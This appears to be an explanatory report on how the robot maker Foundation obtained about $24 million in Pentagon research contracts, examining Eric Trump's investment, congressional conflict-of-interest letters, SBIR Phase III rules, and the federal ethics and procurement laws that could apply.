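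Warren also put written questions to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the sons' ties to contractors, which her office published on 6 May in *Following Armed Services Committee Hearing, Warren Questions Hegseth on Trump Family Pentagon* (2026). She and other senators had already written to him in January and March. The Pentagon replied to the January letter that its Office of Strategic Capital, which lends to and invests in companies, was "committed to upholding the highest ethical standards". The senators complained that it had barely explained how it applied those standards.

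On 4 August Warren, Garcia and Democratic senators Richard Blumenthal and Tammy Duckworth jointly asked Moring to determine which Pentagon awards since January 2025 had gone to companies affiliated with the Trump family, and to review how officials had decided on those awards. They also asked whether officials had given outside investors non-public information before awards became public.

Their letter, which the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren published, sets out 14 cases. Five concern senior Pentagon officials' business ties, including Deputy Secretary Stephen Feinberg's ties to Cerberus, the private equity firm he founded. The other nine concern companies linked to the president's sons. Foundation, the ninth of the 14, is the only case in which the legislators named Eric Trump. The other family cases involve Donald Trump Jr., mostly through 1789 Capital, the venture capital firm where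 he is a partner.

The Foundation entry has two sentences. One gives April 2026 as the date the company received its $24 million in research contracts, which cannot be right because TIME had reported the same contracts in March. The mistake places every contract, including those that came with Boardwalk Robotics, after Eric Trump's investment. The other sentence describes the American Ventures connection. The legislators did not allege that any particular person had done Foundation a favour.

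### How a family connection could work without an order

The critics' most plausible account is that a Pentagon official could favor Foundation to protect her career, even if nobody asked her to and Donald Trump did not know the company existed. Suppose she has to decide whether to extend a robot company's trial. The results are mediocre, and she would normally let the contract lapse, but she knows that the president's son is an investor and has promoted the work on television. Ending the contract might anger someone with power over her career, whereas extending it would cost taxpayers some money without hurting her.

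The legislators cited an expert, quoted in the Washington Post, who thought officials could reasonably see a decision against the family's financial interests as "a dangerous thing". Kathleen Clark, a government ethics scholar at Washington University in St. Louis, made a similar prediction about the drone maker Powerus in *Drone Maker Partly Owned by Trump Sons Bids for Pentagon Contracts*. She called the arrangement corruption and said officials "will feel pressure to use contract awards to enrich the president's family".

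Pentagon officials could have felt pressure over Foundation only if they knew about Eric Trump's connection to the company when they made their decisions. His title became public only in March 2026, so an official who signed a contract before then may not have known he was involved. No Pentagon employee has said publicly that they felt such pressure.

The argument is stronger for decisions the Pentagon has yet to make. The Pentagon could extend the research, order finished robots or drop a supplier that has failed to pay its staff, and the officials who decide will all know that Eric Trump is an investor in the company.

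Kimberly Benza, a spokesperson for the Trump Organization, told the Washington Post that the brothers were "passive, minority investors" with no role in awarding, overseeing or managing government contracts. Even if that description fits Eric Trump despite his advisory title, officials could still worry about how the president would react, whether or not his son did anything. Powerus co-founder Brett Velicovich said that his company's focus "has nothing to do with politics", which may be true but still not reassure officials.

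Asked about possible conflicts over the Powerus investment, Eric Trump said he was "incredibly proud to invest in companies I believe in", according to The Republic. Believing in a company is a good reason to buy its shares, but it does not protect an official who turns the company down.

The Pentagon told Congress that it controls conflicts through "the diligent collection and review of financial disclosure forms for employees". Such forms can reveal that an official owns shares in a contractor. In one case from the August letter, Under Secretary Emil Michael held a stake worth between $500,000 and $1 million in Elon Musk's AI company xAI while he oversaw the Pentagon's AI work. The Office of Government Ethics eventually ordered him to sell it. But Garcia made a good objection, which is much the same as saying that an official who owns no shares but fears for her job has nothing to disclose.

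Joel Valdez, the acting Pentagon press secretary, gave the other answer, saying that "No company receives preferential treatment". He directly denied the critics' allegation but offered no records that would let outsiders check his claim. Useful records would show how evaluators scored Foundation against its competitors, or why they considered no competitors, and whether anyone overruled them.

The critics' claim is also hard to prove. If fear leaves no evidence, any award to a family-linked company can look like a result of fear, even one the company deserved. The critics would need to find awards that went against the evaluators' advice, or show that companies with Trump investors did better than similar companies without them.

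Taken to its conclusion, the argument would also keep the president's relatives out of a large part of the economy, since many ordinary businesses sell something to the government. The ethics experts the Post consulted made a narrower argument, that the brothers should stay out of companies whose main business is seeking government contracts. Foundation is a borderline case, because it leases robots to factories but has increasingly presented itself as a military company.

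### Direct steering and inside information

Critics also suspect that people in power have intervened for particular companies. The best-documented example is Vulcan Elements, which received a $620 million loan commitment from the Office of Strategic Capital in 2025, the same year 1789 Capital invested in it. The Post reported that the company had moved ahead of others waiting for loans, and ProPublica reported that Peter Navarro, a White House official and friend of Donald Trump Jr., had intervened to help it. In June, Senator Elizabeth Warren and four other Democrats demanded an explanation from the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. They said that, if the report was accurate, it showed "a staggering level of corruption and influence peddling" (Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, 2026).

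If the loan was a favor, Valdez's assurance that no company gets preferential treatment was false. Donald Trump Jr.'s spokesperson, Andy Surabian, said Trump Jr. is a private citizen who has never served in government and does not deal with the government on behalf of his companies. That answers the suggestion that Trump Jr. lobbied for the loan, but an official could have helped a friend's company without being asked.

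No comparable report exists about Foundation. Nobody has named an official who intervened for it or a better-qualified company that lost out. The Vulcan case makes steering easier to believe in general, but Vulcan's loan came from a different part of the Pentagon, was about 26 times the value of Foundation's contracts, and involved the firm of Eric's brother, Donald Trump Jr.

The charge of inside information is that the family learns what the government will buy and invests before the public finds out. The award could still be fair, because the abuse would be investing on that early knowledge. If officials instead awarded a contract out of fear, the award would be unfair even if the investor knew nothing in advance.

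Garcia based this charge partly on a remark by Donald Trump Jr., who said that he and 1789 Capital "understand what the administration wants to do" because they had "helped craft some of that messaging". Garcia read this as nearly an open admission of using insider information. That reading goes too far, because someone who helped write campaign messages could understand the administration's priorities without seeing secret documents. In August the legislators added a statement by the president that his children "have inside information" in "almost anything they do". Coming from him, the remark justifies asking questions, but he did not identify an investment or say what anyone had known.

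The charge applies to Foundation only if Eric Trump learned of a coming award, or of a Pentagon plan to spend more on humanoid robots, before he invested in early 2026. There is no public evidence that he did. Benza's statement that the brothers have no role in awarding contracts does not rule out their having heard something from people who do. The Pentagon's disclosure forms cannot settle the matter either, because they list what employees own, not what they tell others. Emails and calendars from the weeks before the investment would be much more useful.

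### Counting the awards

Much of the critics' case depends on a pattern across many companies, and three different totals are in circulation. Garcia wrote in May that companies with family connections had received over $725 million in loans, grants and awards since the president took office. The awards he cited come to about $727 million if the Vulcan loan is counted as $620 million. That loan makes up about 85 percent of his figure, and Foundation about 3 percent.

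In July, The Washington Post counted much more, finding $3.2 billion in government contracts, investments and loans to 15 companies that had taken money from investment firms affiliated with the brothers. It also found $3.1 billion in contract options, which the government can choose to take up later. Foundation's $24 million is 0.75 percent of the $3.2 billion.

SpaceX and Anduril account for most of the $3.2 billion in the Post's count. The August letter lists $2.1 billion for SpaceX and $1 billion for Anduril since 1789 Capital invested in them, which would leave only about $100 million for the other 13 companies. But the letter also lists the $620 million loan to Vulcan and a $900 million Navy contract for Hadrian, a factory automation company. These four amounts add up to more than $3.2 billion, so some are probably the full value of a deal and others the money committed so far.

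The accounts also differ on timing. The legislators wrote that the companies received the $3.2 billion after the Trump-affiliated firms became involved, while The Philadelphia Inquirer reported only that most of it came after Trump returned to office. For example, an award made in spring 2025 to a company that took the family's money that autumn would fit the newspaper's description but not the legislators'.

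On 7 October, ABC News published its own analysis of the government's official contract reporting, counting more than $6 billion in active or promised contracts since the brothers' investments. This is about twice the Post's figure, but the difference may be mainly that ABC's total includes promised money, since the Post's awards and options together come to $6.3 billion. ABC News reported that Anduril had received about $1.8 billion under 135 contracts since 1789 Capital invested in June 2025. On 6 October, the president announced $2.9 billion in Navy support for a new Anduril plant in Baltimore County. If ABC's total includes both amounts, Anduril accounts for roughly three-quarters of it. Foundation accounts for at most 0.4 percent.

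Several of these companies were government suppliers before the brothers had any connection with them. Anduril has held federal contracts since 2019. PsiQuantum had worked with the Air Force Research Laboratory since October 2022 and won another contract, worth $10.8 million, in April 2025, five months before 1789 Capital invested. Investors look for companies that already have customers, so the contracts may have attracted the investment. In July 2026, after that investment, PsiQuantum received its largest government contract, $125 million from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Its earlier record makes that award easier to justify but does not rule out that the new investor made a difference.

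The Post left out SpaceX and Anduril to reduce the distortion from the largest companies. The remaining companies had more than three times as much in government contracts and other funding as they had before Trump's second term. But young companies often grow quickly, and the Pentagon has been moving large sums towards smaller weapons makers, a change with support in both parties. A fair test would compare these companies with start-ups of similar age and technology that had no Trump money, which can't be done with the Post's totals or ABC News'.

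The totals are therefore weak evidence of how Foundation won its contracts. Its small share does not rule out favouritism, since an official could favour a company in awarding $24 million as easily as $1 billion. The Post also reports that Eric Trump's defence technology investments are made through American Ventures, which makes it more likely that at least part of his interest in Foundation is indirect.

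### From a request to an audit

The four legislators had reason to doubt that Moring would act. In March and April 2026 he had turned down four requests from Democrats about conflicts of interest in immigration contracts, senior officials' undeclared past lobbying, layoffs under the Department of Government Efficiency, and the Pentagon's part in acquiring a Qatari jet for the president. The legislators warned that another refusal would raise doubts about his independence.

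IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Audit Targets 'Improper Influence' Risks After Trump Sons-Linked Firms Secured $3.2B* (2026) reported on 21 November that the inspector general was auditing awards to defence technology start-ups, after lawmakers raised concerns about companies with links to the president's sons. So there is now an official inquiry, at least into how the Pentagon makes such awards.

An audit usually tests whether an organisation's rules and controls work, while an investigation looks for wrongdoing by particular people. The audit could show whether the Pentagon's safeguards are adequate, which was Garcia's question, without showing whether anyone favoured Foundation. Foundation is the kind of company the audit concerns, but it is unclear whether the auditors will examine its contracts, which they could easily miss if they sampled only large awards.

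Garcia, the ranking member (senior minority-party member) of the House oversight committee, pointed out that it may investigate "any matter" at "any time". But its Republican chair, James Comer, controlled its subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Republicans had largely avoided the subject. By October, however, one Republican senator had called for the Judiciary Committee to subpoena both Donald Trump Jr. and former president Joe Biden's son Hunter, according to ABC News.

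If Democrats win a chamber of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, they will chair its committees from January 2027. A Democratic chair of the oversight committee could subpoena Foundation's shareholder records, its agreement with Eric Trump and his messages with Pathak about the Pentagon. The committee could also demand the Pentagon's evaluations of the company. The administration might resist handing over its files, and a court fight could take months or years. Foundation and Eric Trump would have less legal protection, since they are private parties and have said that he has no part in government work. On the day of the Fox Business interview, national security lawyer Bradley Moss advised Eric Trump to "preserve your records."

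## Where the $24 million came from

Eric Trump's stake cannot explain any contract that the Pentagon signed before he became involved with Foundation, and accounts differ on when the contracts were signed. He invested in early 2026. The legislators who wrote to the inspector general in August dated the $24 million to April 2026, which would put all of it after his investment. In November, CNBC's sources said the contracts came with Boardwalk Robotics, which Foundation bought in late 2024. If Boardwalk already held all of them by then, officials signed them before Donald Trump returned to office and more than a year before his son invested.

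### The evidence for April 2026

The August letter, published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, cites a 13 July Washington Post article for the $24 million figure. In a May letter, Garcia had already counted the money among awards made since the president took office.

News reports also presented the money as new. In April, Semafor and Fox Business both described the deal as recent. In October, an ABC News analysis called it the company's first contract, relying on what Eric Trump and Pathak had said on Fox while promoting the company. For Anduril and PsiQuantum, the analysis used SAM.gov, the government's official contracting site.

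The full $24 million cannot date from April, because Campbell had reported it in TIME by 11 March. eWeek's *San Francisco Startup Pitches Armed Humanoid Robots to Trump Administration* reported on 26 February that Foundation had contracts worth at least $18 million with the Army, Air Force and Navy, a figure NBC Bay Area had found in federal contracting data. So the contract Eric Trump promoted in April was not the company's first, unless he was talking about money that nobody else has reported.

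The April date most likely comes from the television interview, in which the company presented money it already had as news. Something smaller may also have happened that month, such as an addition to an existing contract. "Recently" is vaguer and could describe a contract signed in January or one that a reporter had only just heard about.

### The evidence for Boardwalk

According to Economy Media's summary of CNBC's report, sources said Foundation acquired the contracts when it bought Boardwalk. Wilkins repeated the claim three days later, but he relied on the same CNBC report, so his article adds no independent support. The Next Web had said in April only that Foundation inherited some of the contracts.

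CNBC's sources are anonymous, but they do not seem to have been protecting anyone. They spoke to the network for an article about unpaid wages and the chief executive's loan, and their account makes Foundation look worse because it means the company bought its Pentagon work instead of winning it. The account also helps Eric Trump, but that seems incidental.

Boardwalk's history makes the claim more plausible. The Pensacola company was designing a humanoid robot for the Army three and a half years before Foundation existed. *SupplyBot*, an entry in inknowvation's award database, describes a machine that would carry supplies to soldiers where ground vehicles cannot go. It would climb ladders, open doors and crawl through windows, and cover roughly the last 100 metres of a delivery. The Army began paying for the study in October 2020.

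Foundation also took over Boardwalk's technology. CNBC reported that the Phantom MK-1 was built on Boardwalk's robot, Alex. Military offices that had been paying for Boardwalk's research could therefore have continued with much the same machine under a new owner. The two robots are not identical, though, since the version of Alex that Boardwalk and its research partner, the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, were preparing to show in April 2026 has no legs.

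"Came with" could mean that Boardwalk signed contracts worth the full $24 million before the sale, or that its earlier research made Foundation eligible for new contracts, some of which the Pentagon signed in 2025 or even 2026. CNBC's sources could honestly have meant either, but only the first would rule out that Eric Trump's investment influenced the awards. The second is possible because of how the government funds research by small companies.

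### How a small research award can lead to a large contract

The Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR) has three phases. In Phase I, an agency pays a company to establish a project's merit, feasibility and commercial potential, according to NIST, the US standards agency. Companies compete for these awards, which are small. The U.S. Army's *Army awards nearly $9M to small businesses* gives a limit of $250,000 for one round.

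Phase II pays for a prototype. A company normally qualifies by completing Phase I, but some agencies let it skip Phase I if it has already done equivalent work. In the same Army round, five companies went directly to Phase II with contracts of up to $1.7 million each.

An agency can also add money to Phase II work it likes. Defense Daily reported that the Air Force gave EpiSci, a California company that makes software for autonomous aircraft and other machines, another $12.4 million this way. It was a sole-source award, meaning the Air Force negotiated only with EpiSci.

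Phase III awards have no standard size limit. An agency pays for them with money from outside the SBIR programme, and they cover work that derives from, extends or completes the earlier research. The agency doesn't need to hold a new competition because the company already competed for the earlier award. Phase III can follow Phase I directly, and a different agency from the one that funded the original research can pay for it. A company that buys an SBIR firm can generally inherit its eligibility for Phase III awards.

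Suppose the Air Force paid Boardwalk to develop a robot arm in 2023, and in February 2026 the Navy wanted the same arm to inspect ships. The Navy could sign a Phase III contract with Foundation without inviting other robot makers to bid. It would be true that the contract came with Boardwalk, even though a Navy official decided to award it after Eric Trump had invested.

### What a Phase III award is

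A Phase III award is an agreement to pay for particular work, with a date and a value. It does not make a company an approved vendor, because no such status exists. Any company that wants federal contracts has to register with the government, including one that has won only a Phase I award. Many reports nonetheless describe Phase III as a kind of official approval. Campbell wrote that it effectively made Foundation "an approved military vendor", and The Next Web and The New Republic said much the same. The Deep Dive's *Corruption In Plain Sight* came closer when it called Phase III a pathway from federally funded research to commercialisation.

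Two contracts held by other companies show what such an agreement looks like. The Air Force gave Firestorm Labs, a drone maker in San Diego, a sole-source Phase III contract that runs until December 2031. The Air Force can spend up to $100 million under it, but Defense Daily reported that it committed only $5,000 at signing. The second contract, which went to Skyward Federal, the only bidder, is worth up to $2.56 million. The Air Force had committed $1.07 million of that, or 42 percent, according to OrangeSlices AI's *Skyward Federal secures US Air Force AF TENCAP Talon Revolution*.

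A Phase III award shows only that some office wanted more work done on a line of research. Calling it a certificate suggests that the Pentagon examined Foundation and found it fit to supply the armed forces, which makes the company's robots sound better tested than they are.

It also hides the critics' main concern, that an official chose this company without comparing it with rivals. This is normal for Phase III and is not in itself a sign of favouritism. But it would make a favour easier to grant and harder to detect, because there would be no losing bidder to complain and no rival scores to check.

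If Foundation reached $24 million by adding up contract ceilings, the Pentagon may have committed far less. A $24 million ceiling would mean about $10 million committed at Skyward's ratio and $1,200 at Firestorm's. Foundation's failure to pay its staff in October 2026 is consistent with much of the money not having arrived, but the company could equally have spent it on the research.

### The awards that can be identified

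Three awards to Boardwalk can be identified individually, and a fourth, the Phase III award, is known only from press reports.

| Award | Agency | Dates | Reported value | Money committed | Part of the $24 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SupplyBot, SBIR Phase I | Army | October 2020 to October 2021 | $111,359 | Not listed separately | Probably not, because the work ended three years before the sale |
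| Handler, SBIR Phase I | NASA | July 2023 to February 2024 | $156,499 | Not listed separately | No, because NASA is not part of the Pentagon |
| SBIR award, phase not stated | Air Force | Before the sale in late 2024 | About $1.8 million | Unknown | Yes |
| SBIR Phase III | Unknown | By 11 March 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |

The NASA project was software to help a robot recognise objects and work out where to grip them, according to the government's award record for *Handler* (2023). The money did not come from the Pentagon, but the project may still matter because any agency can award a Phase III contract for work that grew out of it. Foundation wants its robots to handle tools and weapons, which would need such software.

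The $1.8 million Air Force award, 7.5 percent of the $24 million, is the only part that can be tied to a particular contract from before the sale. The Next Web did not say which phase the award belonged to, but the amount is far too large for a typical Phase I award and about right for Phase II.

Boardwalk's two Phase I awards total about $268,000. The $24 million is roughly 90 times that, so if Boardwalk had signed contracts for all of it by late 2024, it must have won much larger ones too. Ordinary Phase II awards would hardly be enough, since Boardwalk would have needed 12 of them even at $2 million each. One large Phase III contract, or an addition like the one EpiSci received, could explain the total much more easily.

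Some of the agreements may also be newer than the sale. The Next Web reported that the contracts include agreements to test humanoid robots in breaching scenarios. Boardwalk could have agreed to such tests before 2025, but they fit Foundation's plans for the Phantom better than they fit either Phase I project. The services may have added the tests to an older contract or signed a new one.

NBC Bay Area found $18 million of the $24 million in federal data, so that portion is better supported than the rest. It presumably includes the Air Force award. But eWeek reported the $18 million only as a total, which doesn't show which contracts Boardwalk had signed before the sale, or whether it counts contract ceilings or committed money.

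The last $6 million, a quarter of the total, appears only in press reports that probably got the figure from Foundation. The company's word alone is weak evidence, because it exaggerated its business in claims about General Motors that it made to investors in 2024. But Foundation didn't necessarily invent the difference, since NBC Bay Area gave only a minimum and may have counted committed money while Foundation counted the contracts' maximum values.

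### Which awards his investment could have affected

Officials probably signed most of the $18 million in contracts before Eric Trump invested. The Pentagon withholds details of its awards for up to 90 days for security reasons, according to OrangeSlices AI. With the full delay, a contract visible in the federal data on 26 February 2026 would date from 28 November 2025 or earlier. Some details come out sooner, so NBC Bay Area could have seen a contract from January. But for Trump's investment to explain even part of the $18 million, an official would have had to sign a contract after he invested, in the eight weeks or so between New Year's Day and 26 February, and the Pentagon would have had to release the details early.

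The same delay could account for the missing $6 million. Contracts signed in December, January or February might have been too recent for NBC Bay Area to see, but Foundation would have known about them and could have included them in the total that TIME published in March. Of the $24 million, this $6 million is the most likely to date from around the time Eric Trump invested. The Pentagon may also have signed a new contract in the 13 days between the two reports.

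If a contract predates Eric Trump's stake in Foundation, his stake can't explain the award, but that doesn't quite rule out his family's. If American Ventures invested in Foundation in the second half of 2025, a contract from that autumn could have come after a Trump-linked investment and before his own. The officials who signed it may not have known of the connection.

Officials can commit more money to a contract after it begins. After signing the Firestorm contract, the Air Force could still commit another $99,995,000 under it, and officials will decide each time whether to spend more. If one of Boardwalk's contracts works the same way, it could date from 2023 and still have received most of its money in 2026. Officials can also extend a contract or change the work it covers. Each of these is a new decision, so the dates of these decisions matter as much as the date the contract was signed.

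Any future contract will come after Eric Trump's investment. In February, eWeek reported that Foundation's leaders were in active discussions with Trump administration officials about arming the robots. Pathak later told Fox News that the company was "in conversations with almost all national security government bodies", as quoted by Wilkins. The Air Force has also invited small companies to propose ways of managing fleets of humanoid robots, with awards of up to $2 million each, according to a 2026 listing on the grants site Granted AI. There is no sign that Foundation has applied, but Trump's role could matter for this kind of award.

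NBC Bay Area found the contracts in federal data, which should also show their dates and any later additions. It is worth searching that data under Boardwalk's name as well as Foundation's. *Meet ‘Alex’* (Curry, 2026) still described Boardwalk as the research institute's commercial partner in April 2026, so the company seems to have kept its name after the sale, and some of the contracts may have stayed under it.

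The Phase III award is the first to look for, because it may be the largest and the Pentagon could have made it without a competition. If the Pentagon signed it in 2024 or 2025 and has added no money since, the critics lose most of their case about how Foundation got the $24 million. If the Pentagon signed it in the first ten weeks of 2026, it chose Foundation at about the time the president's son was joining the company, and its reasons would deserve a close look.

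## What federal ethics and contracting law forbids

If the Pentagon signed the Phase III contract a week after Eric Trump invested, the timing alone would not break any federal ethics law. The main laws restrict government employees. Eric Trump is not one, and his father is exempt from most of these laws. Pentagon and White House officials are covered, and they would break the rules by favouring Foundation or passing on secrets. Signing a contract with a company in which the president's son has a stake would not in itself break them.

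### The criminal statute on officials' own interests

Section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime for executive branch officials to work on a contract or other government matter in which they know they have a financial interest. The ban applies only if they take part "personally and substantially", for example by approving the contract or giving advice on it. It also covers temporary and part-time employees.

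An official's interests include those of a spouse, a minor child, a general partner, a prospective employer, and an organisation the official works for or helps to run, but not those of an adult child. Eric Trump is in his forties, so his stake in Foundation would not count as his father's even if the statute applied to presidents. The president would have an interest of his own if he had put some of his own money into the investment, perhaps through a family business he owns.

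Pentagon officials can benefit from the same gap. Stratolaunch, a hypersonics company owned by Cerberus, has a $90.8 million Pentagon contract. According to the August letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, Deputy Secretary Feinberg, who founded Cerberus, divested but reserved the right to move his stake into trusts for his adult children. Section 208 would not count the children's profits as his.

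The president has a broader exemption. Section 202 of the same title of the U.S. Code excludes the president, the vice president, members of Congress and federal judges from the terms "officer" and "employee" in section 208. Congress added this definition in 1989. The usual justification is that a president's decisions affect almost every business, so he would constantly have to step aside. CNBC's Joe Kernen made this argument to Donald Trump in an interview on 2 July 2026, saying recusal "just isn't feasible". Trump replied that he had not known about the rule.

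That reasoning is convincing for trade or energy policy, which nobody else can decide for the president, but weaker for a research contract with one robot company, which a president could easily leave to others.

An official who worked on Foundation's contracts could have breached section 208 only if they owned shares in the company, had invested in the American Ventures vehicle that backed it, or were negotiating for a job there. Even then, the official could have acted lawfully if they had obtained a written waiver in advance or the Office of Government Ethics had exempted the interest as too small to matter. Neither Garcia's letter in May nor the joint letter in August identifies an official with a financial interest in Foundation.

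The president's exemption does not cover bribery, which falls under a different section. A bribery case would require a deal, such as an official steering a contract to Foundation in return for the company giving Eric Trump shares. A benefit to a relative can count as a bribe. But the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling on presidential immunity would make it very hard to prosecute a president over an official act.

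### The impartiality rule

The conduct rules for federal employees cover more family members. Under the Office of Government Ethics' *Personal and business relationships* (2025), section 2635.502 of the federal ethics regulations, employees should stay out of a contract if they have a "covered relationship" with one of the parties and a reasonable person who knew the facts would question their impartiality. An employee has a covered relationship with any company where a parent, spouse or child, including an adult child, is a director, consultant, contractor or employee. The employee may still take part if an authorised official at their agency clears them.

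Eric Trump's title therefore matters more than his shares. If an ordinary Pentagon employee's son were chief strategy advisor to Foundation, the employee would have a covered relationship with the company, provided the job amounted to consulting or employment. An adult son who lived elsewhere and only owned shares would not create a covered relationship on that basis.

Two Pentagon examples in the regulation show how much the relative's or friend's work matters. In one, an employee who tests aircraft electronics learns that an adult child has joined the manufacturer's human resources department. The employee can reasonably continue testing, because the child's work is unrelated to the electronics. In the other, an employee is testing a jet engine, and the employee's best friend is in charge of promoting it. The regulation doesn't define friendship as a covered relationship, but a reasonable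 person would probably still question the employee's impartiality. Eric Trump's television appearance for Foundation looks much more like the friend's promotional work than the child's work in human resources.

The president is again exempt. He counts as an employee only for the rules on gifts, according to the *Standards of Ethical Conduct for Employees of the Executive Branch* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. Donald Trump therefore does not have to stay out of a decision about Foundation, although a Pentagon employee whose son had the same role probably would have to.

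Most Pentagon officials have no family tie to Eric Trump, but his father is ultimately their boss. The regulation does tell employees who are worried about other circumstances to use the same process, which could apply to someone who owed their job to the family. Warren, Blumenthal and Kim (2026) cited a New York Times report that Donald Trump Jr. had helped screen candidates for senior Pentagon posts after the 2024 election. An official chosen that way would have good reason to ask for ethics advice before handling a company the brothers had backed.

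But recusal is a poor remedy for fear of the president, because whoever takes over the file also works for him. It may also leave no record, since most employees do not have to put a recusal in writing, and an agency does not have to document its permission for an employee to take part unless someone asks. If auditors found no paperwork about Foundation, they would not know whether officials had ignored the rule or followed it.

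### Favours and misuse of office

Another regulation, section 2635.702, bars federal employees from using their positions for the private gain of friends, relatives or business associates. The watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, or CREW (2026), relied on it in a June letter asking the White House counsel and the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate the loan to Vulcan Elements.

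The letter describes an official example in which an employee asks about the delay to a friend's export licence and asks the agency to speed up the decision. This breaks the rule even though the employee does not ask the agency to approve the licence. It may also break a criminal law against acting as someone else's agent before the government.

CREW argued that if Navarro or anyone else in the administration had sought preferential treatment for Vulcan, that person "likely violated federal ethics rules", and so did any Pentagon official who complied. It also acknowledged that public reporting had produced no evidence that Trump Jr. or 1789 Capital discussed the loan with a government employee. On this view, officials can break the rules to benefit a president's son who has done nothing wrong himself, so they could have treated Foundation improperly even if Eric Trump has no part in government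 contract work, as he says.

The closest equivalent for Foundation would be a message from a White House aide asking the Army to speed up the company's contract, or an instruction to overlook a poor test result. The August letter contains no such allegation.

An official might also favour Foundation without being asked. The general principles in the conduct rules require employees to act impartially and give no private organisation preferential treatment. An official who extended a mediocre robot trial only because the president's son had invested would break that rule, whether she acted from loyalty or fear. Her written reasons or a remark to a colleague could be evidence of the breach.

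Enforcement depends largely on the Pentagon. An agency can reprimand, suspend, demote or dismiss an employee who breaks the conduct rules, and the director of the Office of Government Ethics can order corrective action or recommend discipline. A competitor cannot sue over a breach because, according to the eCFR, the rules create no right that a court can enforce. Employees who disclose all relevant facts to an ethics official and follow the official's advice in good faith cannot be disciplined under these rules, but they can still be criminally prosecuted.

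### The contracting rules

The Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs most government purchasing, has stricter language. The passage that CREW quoted requires officials to do business "with complete impartiality and with preferential treatment for none" and directs them to avoid even the appearance of a conflict of interest in dealings with contractors.

This passage is the strongest legal text for Foundation's critics, because they can argue that the arrangement looks bad without proving that anyone acted corruptly. But it covers officials' conduct and does not disqualify a company because of its investors. A contracting officer with no connection to the Trumps could sign with Foundation on the merits and cite the test results. Rejecting a qualified company only because a Trump owned part of it could also be unfair.

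Under the same passage, officials should have "no reluctance to make a full public disclosure of their actions". The Pentagon could meet this test by publishing its reasons for choosing Foundation and removing only sensitive details.

CREW also cited the requirement for full and open competition, which dates from a 1984 law. That argument may be weaker against Foundation than against another supplier, because Phase III awards need no new competition. But if officials used Phase III to pay for work unrelated to Boardwalk's earlier projects, they avoided competition without a legal basis. Auditors could check this by comparing those projects with the work described in Foundation's contract. For example, software for gripping objects could plausibly lead to a robot that places a charge on a door, while a study of supply deliveries would be a weaker basis for tests with firearms.

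The government is rewriting the regulation and published proposed changes to 20 of its parts on 23 June 2026, according to *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The wording CREW quoted earlier that month may therefore change or move, but the rules in force when officials made an award would still apply to that award.

### Leaks and the "inside information" remark

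Garcia had asked what stops officials from giving contract plans to the president's family. Section 2102 of title 41 of the U.S. Code, often called the Procurement Integrity Act, is part of the answer. It forbids officials from knowingly disclosing a company's bid, or the government's evaluation of bids, before they award the contract. It also forbids anyone from knowingly obtaining such information, so it is one of the few rules in this section that Eric Trump himself could break.

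The ban would cover a rival's price or the evaluators' ranking of robot makers, but not a tip that the Pentagon planned to spend more on humanoid robots. It applies only to contracts awarded through competitive procedures, so a Phase III award made without a new competition may fall outside it.

The conduct rules fill part of this gap by forbidding employees to let anyone improperly use non-public government information for private gain. These rules would not apply to Eric Trump as the recipient of the tip about spending, but an official who gave it to him could face discipline. To show a breach of either rule, investigators would need evidence such as a message that gave Eric Trump or Pathak the information before its release.

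The August letter presents the president's remark that his children "have inside information" as an admission. He made it in the same CNBC interview in which Kernen raised section 208. According to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *Joe Kernen Interviews President Trump for CNBC in the Oval Office* (2026), Trump said he felt bad for his children because the presidency is so powerful that anything they do looks like a conflict. If they bought a cupcake company, he said, the energy used to bake the cupcakes would connect it to his energy policy, "so therefore you have a conflict". He then said that if they bought an energy-efficient truck, "they have inside information", and that he tells them to stay away from as much as they can.

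The fact-checking site Snopes judged that posts about the remark were a "reasonable approximation" of what he said but lacked key context. In their letter, the legislators quoted his words accurately but also left out context, namely the truck, which shows that he was complaining about how easily people can accuse his children.

The remark is therefore poor evidence of a leak. In it, though, the president accepted that his children's investments create conflicts, while his spokesperson had said in April that there were none. His advice to them to stay away is also hard to reconcile with Eric Trump's role at a company that sells to the armed forces his father commands.

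### Lobbying registration

Eric Trump would have to be listed on a lobbying registration only if he met the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995's definition of a lobbyist. A lobbyist, under that definition, receives compensation from a client, contacts senior officials on the client's behalf more than once, and spends at least 20 percent of his time working for that client on lobbying over a three-month period. Shares given in return for the work could count as compensation.

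His Fox Business interview is not a lobbying contact, because the law excludes statements made on television. The law mainly covers contacts with political appointees, White House staff, and generals and admirals, so a call to the defense secretary about Foundation's contract would normally count, while a call to an ordinary contracting officer usually would not. A single conversation with his father would not make him a lobbyist, however much it helped Foundation.

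Investigators would therefore need to know whether Foundation paid Eric Trump, whom he contacted and how he divided his time. His spokesperson has denied any "government contract work," which implies that he had no reason to register as a lobbyist. The denial does not cover Pathak and other executives, who have talked with administration officials about arming the robots. They would also be below the threshold if lobbying took up less than a fifth of their work for the company.

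### Lawful but improper

Ethics lawyers often object to an arrangement without claiming to know that anyone broke the law. In a comment quoted by Warren and colleagues, Kedric Payne of the Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter government ethics, said it was not certain "if, or how, the president may have influenced" the Vulcan loan, but that it fell "under the cloud of conflicts of interest" surrounding the administration. Kathleen Clark was harsher about Powerus, calling the brothers' arrangement there corruption.

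Payne's distinction fits Foundation well. The president's son can lawfully advise and promote a military supplier while his father remains in charge of the Pentagon, its customer. Officials still have a reason to favour the company, and under the law it is mostly up to them to resist.

### The proposals in the 2027 defence bill

Congress considered tighter rules in 2026 as part of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, the annual defence policy bill. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office described two proposals in the August letter. Section 903 of the Senate bill, S. 4784, would require a new code of conduct for employees of the Office of Strategic Capital and the Pentagon's other investment offices. The other proposal would stop the Office of Strategic Capital from buying stakes in companies partly owned by the president, the vice president, cabinet members, certain other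 officials or their families. The legislators wrote only that the Senate Armed Services Committee had "considered" this ban.

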